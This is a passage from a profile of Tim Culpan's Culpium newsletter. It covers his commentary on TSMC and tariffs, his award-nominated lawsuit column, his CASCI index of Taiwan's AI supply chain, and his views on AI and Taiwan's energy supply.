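A tax on only stand-alone chips would miss most of the trade, because Nvidia sells its main AI products as modules or complete systems. It would hit American companies such as Intel and AMD, which relied on TSMC for their best chips. Culpan calculated that a 100 percent tariff would raise the price of one Intel processor from $256 to $512. That is a worst case, because customs officers charge a tariff on a product's value at the border, which may be well below its retail price. A broader tax would raise the cost of AI data centres and make assembling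 servers in Texas less attractive. TSMC would suffer least, because its customers had no alternative supplier.

Culpan said he did not know whether Trump would go ahead. He thought Trump mainly wanted TSMC to promise more investment. He suggested that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, offer a vague pledge, repeat some old plans and mention research and packaging.

Within weeks, Wei was at the White House promising another $100 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the money was for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, a considerably more specific plan than Culpan had advised. TSMC and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, attributed the plan to customer demand and denied that Trump had pressured them. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Trump, Tariffs, Taiwan & Chips* (2025) found that the pledge appeared to have delayed the tariffs. Late that year Culpan wrote that Trump had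 not followed through on his threat and that it had probably been posturing, a firmer view than he had held in February.

In the same column, Culpan predicted that AI chips would run so hot that data centres would have to cool them with liquid, most likely by submerging whole racks of servers in a bath. He was right about the liquid, but the big Nvidia servers he described to Ghost Island Media in 2026 had tubes of coolant running through them, a less drastic change than immersion.

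### The SOPA award

Shortly after Trump's election victory, Culpan published the article that earned Culpium its nomination for one of the annual journalism awards run by the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA). *TSMC Built a Bamboo Ladder. Trump Might Yet Shake It* (2024) covers a lawsuit by Deborah Howington, a human resources executive at TSMC in California, who accused the company of favouring East Asian employees. A dozen others had joined her.

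Culpan thought the racial claim was weak because it relied on TSMC's preference for people who speak Mandarin. Many East Asians do not speak it, and he had met TSMC employees of other races who did. Engineers from Taiwan also had to teach the Americans, so a shared language was useful. But he thought the company was foolish to leave other employees out when it was short of engineers. Taiwanese staff told him firmly that they were not racist, while some of their foreign colleagues felt marginalised.

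The title refers to Morris Chang, whose career at Texas Instruments may have stalled because of his race. He built TSMC into a company where thousands of Taiwanese could rise. Culpan saw a dilemma for Trump, who opposed diversity programmes but also wanted companies to hire Americans. Letting TSMC choose its own staff would fit his opposition to those programmes, but pressing it to hire more Americans would come close to the diversity argument he rejected. Culpan argued that the United States had to "let TSMC be TSMC" if it wanted the company's technology.

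He was too sure that the courts would quickly dismiss the racial claim. American employment law also allows people to challenge a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, which he did not discuss. His observation that turnover seemed higher among employees who were not East Asian could support Howington's case as well as his own argument.

The piece received an Honorable Mention, the second prize, for opinion writing in the regional and local group, according to SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2025). The Straits Times of Singapore won with a column on Malaysia's next generation of leaders. Bloomberg News, Culpan's former employer, won the opinion writing award in the global group.

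Culpan had announced a break from publishing at the end of the February tariff column. Apart from the short post about the nomination, he published nothing more in Culpium until late 2025. On his return he promised exclusive news, analysis backed by evidence, investigations and more about Taiwan's domestic politics, and said he would not rewrite press releases. Dozens of readers had already pledged to pay, but he kept the newsletter free for the time being.

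## Culpium in 2026: exclusives, a supply-chain index and a podcast

In January 2026 Culpan reported that Apple, for years TSMC's dominant customer, now had to compete with AI chip designers for space in the chipmaker's factories. According to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026), C.C. Wei had visited Apple in August 2025 and told its executives to accept the largest price rise in years. Capacity was a bigger problem for Apple, since AI chips from Nvidia and AMD take up more of each wafer and TSMC no longer guaranteed Apple's designs a place in its almost two dozen fabs.

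### Whether Nvidia had overtaken Apple

Culpan attributed the news about capacity to unnamed sources. He was more careful with a second claim, that Nvidia had probably been TSMC's largest customer in at least one or two quarters of 2025. He based this on both supply-chain sources and his own analysis, without saying which parts came from which. His sources also thought that if Nvidia had not been the largest customer for 2025 as a whole, it almost certainly would be in 2026. When he asked TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, about the ranking, Huang replied, "We don't discuss that."

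The analysis used public figures. Culpan estimated that Nvidia's sales would grow 62 percent in its financial year to January 2026, while Apple's sales of products would grow 3.6 percent in calendar 2025. If each company's spending at TSMC had grown as fast as its sales, Nvidia's spending would have risen relative to Apple's by:

1.62 ÷ 1.036 ≈ 1.56

Nvidia would then have passed Apple for the year if it had spent at least 64 percent as much as Apple the year before. The assumption is rough, because a company can raise its prices or run down its inventory without buying more wafers. The growth rates suggest Nvidia was catching up quickly, but they can't show when it took the lead.

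Jensen Huang supported the main point later that month when he said on a podcast that Nvidia was "TSMC's largest customer now," according to eWeek's *Huang* (2026). Jensen Huang knows what Nvidia pays TSMC, but not necessarily what Apple pays. He also did not say when Nvidia took the lead, so his remark does not confirm the claim about 2025, nor does it show whether Apple was struggling to get capacity. eWeek treated reports of higher prices and lost priority for Apple as unconfirmed, and cited estimates that Nvidia accounted for about 13 percent of TSMC's revenue, which seems low for the largest customer. Culpan had estimated in 2022 that Apple alone used up to 20 percent of TSMC's capacity.

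Culpan expected TSMC's annual report to settle the full-year ranking. These reports give the largest customers' shares of revenue but use labels such as "Customer A", so readers have to infer the names. Annual shares also cannot show who led in a particular quarter, so Culpan's quarterly claims still depend on his sources and estimates.

Culpan expected Apple to remain important. TSMC was making Apple's chips in at least a dozen fabs, while Nvidia's orders were concentrated on the newest processes. One of these, a node called A16 (unrelated to Apple's A16 processor), was best suited to AI chips. The next node, due in about 2028, would also suit phones, so Culpan thought Apple might have to compete for capacity for only a year or two.

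In the article, Culpan also defended TSMC against critics, including the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought it was expanding too slowly. Culpan replied that TSMC would be left with the factories if demand fell. In 2024 it spent more than 33 percent of its revenue on property, plant and equipment, compared with 15 percent at Google's parent, Alphabet, and 2.5 percent at Nvidia. A new factory takes two to three years to build, and TSMC has to pay for the equipment however few chips it sells.

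This explains TSMC's caution well, but the company soon became less cautious. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. By July it had raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to ABC News' *Taiwan computer chipmaker TSMC pledges another $100B to expand US chipmaking capacity* (2026). Evans could reasonably cite the increase as support for his view.

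### How CASCI works

In March 2026 Culpium published *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data*, Culpan's guide to following AI hardware through Taiwanese companies' sales. A month later he drew on his training in economics to turn the method into the Culpium AI Supply Chain Index (CASCI).

The index starts with the monthly revenue reports that more than 1,000 listed companies file in a standard format on a public website. Each report also includes figures for the previous month, the same month a year earlier and the year to date. Many of these companies make bicycles or textiles or run restaurants. Culpan went through annual reports, earnings calls and customers' announcements to find those that earned a significant part of their revenue from AI and were major players in their market segment. He told Ghost Island Media that he had chosen 35.

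He divides them into four tiers. The lead times below are his rules of thumb for how far each stage precedes a finished product, and he warned of many exceptions.

| Tier | Work | Example | Time before finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Building and equipping factories | Chroma ATE, test equipment | 24 to 36 months |
| Upstream | Chips and basic components | TSMC | 6 to 18 months |
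| Midstream | Modules, power supplies, cooling and metal parts | Delta Electronics | 3 to 6 months |
| Downstream | Assembling servers | Quanta | 0 to 6 months |

Some of the suppliers had little to do with technology before AI. Culpan gave the example of companies that made the metal runners for filing cabinets. An AI server slides out of its rack like a drawer, but it is very heavy, so it needs runners strong enough to hold it.

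Culpan then combines the companies' figures. Weighting them by revenue or market value would let TSMC and Foxconn dominate the index, while weighting them equally would make a tiny circuit-board maker count as much as TSMC. He wrote in Culpium that he had chosen weighting and smoothing techniques that the OECD and the US Federal Reserve use in major statistical series. He did not name the techniques, publish the weights or give a base period, and a reader later asked under one of the monthly posts how he calculated the index.

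Taiwan's supply chain also has gaps. Culpan wrote that its companies were not players in DRAM, the main type of computer memory, although Nanya, which he had listed as an upstream company in March, makes it. Taiwanese companies are also not major suppliers of chipmaking machines. He fills these gaps indirectly. For example, Foxconn's revenue includes the cost of the memory it buys for servers, though higher memory prices can raise that revenue even if Foxconn builds no more servers. The local companies that fit out TSMC's fabs tend to follow the same trends as foreign equipment makers.

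The reading for July 2026 shows what the index can and cannot tell a reader. It appeared in August in Culpium's *AI Server Growth Rebounds After Months of Weakness, CASCI Data Shows* (2026):

140.9 in June + 4.4 = 145.3 in July

4.4 ÷ 140.9 ≈ 3.1 percent

The index rose 3.1 percent in a month, its largest gain in points for six months. The suppliers' combined revenue may not have risen by the same percentage, because Culpan weighted and smoothed the figures first. The index value of 145.3 is useful mainly for comparison with other months, since without a base period it cannot be read as 45.3 percent above any particular date.

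### The readings from March to July

| Month, 2026 | CASCI | Change in points | Main developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 135.7 | +0.2 | Chips and components sped up |
| April | 137.8 | +2.1 | Chips strong, midstream and capacity slowed |
| May | 139.5 | +1.7 | Equipment boomed, server assembly weakened |
| June | 140.9 | +1.4 | Chips sped up, server assembly slowed again |
| July | 145.3 | +4.4 | Server assembly and basic components strong |

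The overall index rose every month. The "weakness" in the August headline referred to server assembly, which was still growing, but more slowly. In the first edition, Culpium's *CASCI Composite Signals Hot AI Server Growth* (2026), Culpan described growth at the assemblers as strong but flat for three months. In April he saw early signs of a possible pause. In May he called assembly significantly weak but thought it was too early to worry, because new products were coming, including servers based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

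He was more worried in June. In Culpium's *AI Server Makers are Under Strain, CASCI Data Shows* (2026), he reported that assemblers were growing at their slowest pace in at least six months while chip suppliers were speeding up. TSMC's revenue that month was 58 percent higher than a year earlier in US dollars. If assemblers could not use the chips quickly enough, unsold stock would build up. He could not check this directly because Taiwan's monthly figures do not include inventories. He advised readers to watch whether big server buyers stopped raising their spending plans.

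An accounting change also contributed to the slowdown. Many assemblers had begun letting customers buy the parts and send them to the factory. For example, an assembler that buys $90 of parts and sells the finished product for $100 records $100 in revenue. If the customer supplies the parts, the assembler records only the $10 it charges for its work, even though the product is the same. Culpan concluded that this change explained only part of the slowdown, but he did not publish the calculation.

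Data from outside Culpium did not show much strain. In *AI server tracker*, a report in the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, Joseph Chen (2026) found triple-digit gains in the AI supply chain in May, with server makers surging. The research firm IDC put worldwide server revenue at a record $166.3 billion in the second quarter, up 52 percent from a year earlier (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). Neither result rules out a slowdown, since earlier growth could have been even faster. Stolarski and colleagues also found that branded server companies were gaining market share from manufacturers that sell directly to large buyers. This may have hurt some Taiwanese assemblers, although they also build servers for the brands.

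July's rebound suggests that Culpan's calmer view in May was better. Several of his other monthly conclusions were also soon outdated. In Culpium's *CASCI Data Points to Massive AI Capacity Ramp* (2026), he wrote that the midstream pause had lasted too long to be a "temporary blip," but in June that tier had its biggest acceleration in six months. The May post also described the growth in factory equipment as unlike anything he had seen, but that growth slowed a month later.

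Culpan had warned readers about the capacity tier from the start. Its companies often record revenue when they deliver a machine or finish a phase of construction, so a jump in May may reflect orders from long before. Culpium's *CASCI Composite Shows AI Chip Strength as Mid-Stream Output Slows* (2026) recommends following this tier over several months. The same caution would have helped with the other tiers, and his March guide advised readers to distrust month-to-month growth. Revenue also reflects past business, and a company can be losing new orders while still delivering old ones.

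By July, a shortage of parts other than memory was limiting suppliers' sales. Low revenue can then reflect too few components rather than weak demand, and readers cannot tell which from the index alone. Growth continued into August but varied widely among suppliers of server cases, cables and the chips that monitor servers remotely, according to another *AI server tracker* report (Charlene Chen, 2026).

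### The newsletter business and the podcast

Culpan had told his first subscribers that the newsletter would be free for a while, "maybe eternity." It was still free in April 2026, when he joked in Culpium that he gave the index away because he was dumb.

In the June edition of CASCI, he announced that Culpium would go behind a paywall in the coming months and that a week later the annual price would rise from $100 to $140. Readers who pledged to pay before then would get the lower price. The "One Thousand True Fans" he had once written about would bring in $100,000 a year at the lower price and $140,000 at the higher one, before fees and taxes.

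In August the index was still free, but only subscribers could read the full report. Culpan let journalists and analysts quote the results if they gave credit and a link, and charged a fee for reproducing a whole report. He described CASCI as one of the industry's most-watched measures and wrote that hedge funds and purchasing managers used it. He gave no names or numbers to support this, and he was preparing to sell subscriptions.

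Culpan also makes a podcast, *Supply Chained*, with Jon of Asianometry, a YouTube channel about technology and business in Asia. They discuss the history of supply chains and how companies make today's technology. The podcast had seven episodes by early June 2026. Culpan told Ghost Island Media that he takes any chance to talk about Taiwanese technology beyond TSMC and Foxconn.

### His views on AI

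In that interview, for the podcast The Taiwan Take, Culpan also gave his fullest account of his views on AI. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had just said the industry was in the third inning of a nine-inning baseball game. Culpan thought it was still in the first. He expected the emphasis to move from training, in which companies build models from huge amounts of data, to inference, in which the models answer users' questions. More inference would then move from large data centres to phones and personal computers, and later AI would control robots in factories.

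The host also asked whether the boom was a bubble, and Culpan did not answer directly. In his January article on Apple, he had written that the boom would not last forever and that the bubble might burst or slowly deflate. The two views are compatible, because investors can spend too much on a technology that is still young. His forecast could be bad for some companies in CASCI, because customers may need fewer of the big servers that Taiwan assembles if phones and laptops do more of the work.

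Culpan was more concerned about Taiwan's electricity supply. TSMC uses about 8 percent of the island's electricity, a share that could reach 24 percent by 2030, and Taiwan imports almost all its energy. The premier had said there would be no shortage before 2032, but Culpan objected that enough generating capacity does not help if the grid cannot deliver power reliably. He distrusted the state power company, Taipower, too much to favour nuclear energy, and blamed local purchasing rules for driving away foreign wind-power companies. He thought Taiwan could fix the problem in a couple of years if its political parties cooperated, but he was not optimistic that they would.

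He compared worries about the wider dangers of AI to earlier ones about jazz, rock music and television. But he made an exception for social media, which he was convinced had badly harmed children's development. He cited the bestselling book *The Anxious Generation* and children he had seen absorbed in their phones in restaurants. The exception weakens the comparison, because people were then right to fear at least one new medium. However, his practical advice does not depend on the comparison. He thought schools should decide which older skills, such as handwriting, children still need, and he did not know what politicians meant when they said every child should learn to "use AI."

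Culpan uses AI to help with code, mainly to remember syntax or how a software library works, though he still enjoys writing the code himself. He does not use it to write, because he thinks by writing. He also does not use it to summarise documents. He said even a completely accurate summary could miss what is "between the lines" of a company's share prospectus. A summary of the contracts he read for his AMD investigation, for example, might have left out the terms he was looking for.

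### The $200 billion forecast

In the same interview, Culpan forecast that TSMC's American pledges would soon rise from $165 billion to more than $200 billion. Less than two months later, on 16 July, TSMC added $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion.

Culpan had expected Wei to make the announcement in the United States, at a time that suited Trump politically, but Wei made it during TSMC's quarterly earnings conference. An event closer to his prediction took place on 4 December, when Wei and Trump attended the groundbreaking for a fifth fab in Phoenix. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion there and Trump put the total at $365 billion. But TSMC confirmed that the total was still $265 billion, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment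 Figure* (2026).

The forecast was correct on either figure. Culpan based it on what people told him about TSMC's plans, so it is better evidence of his industry contacts than of his ability to predict events from public data.
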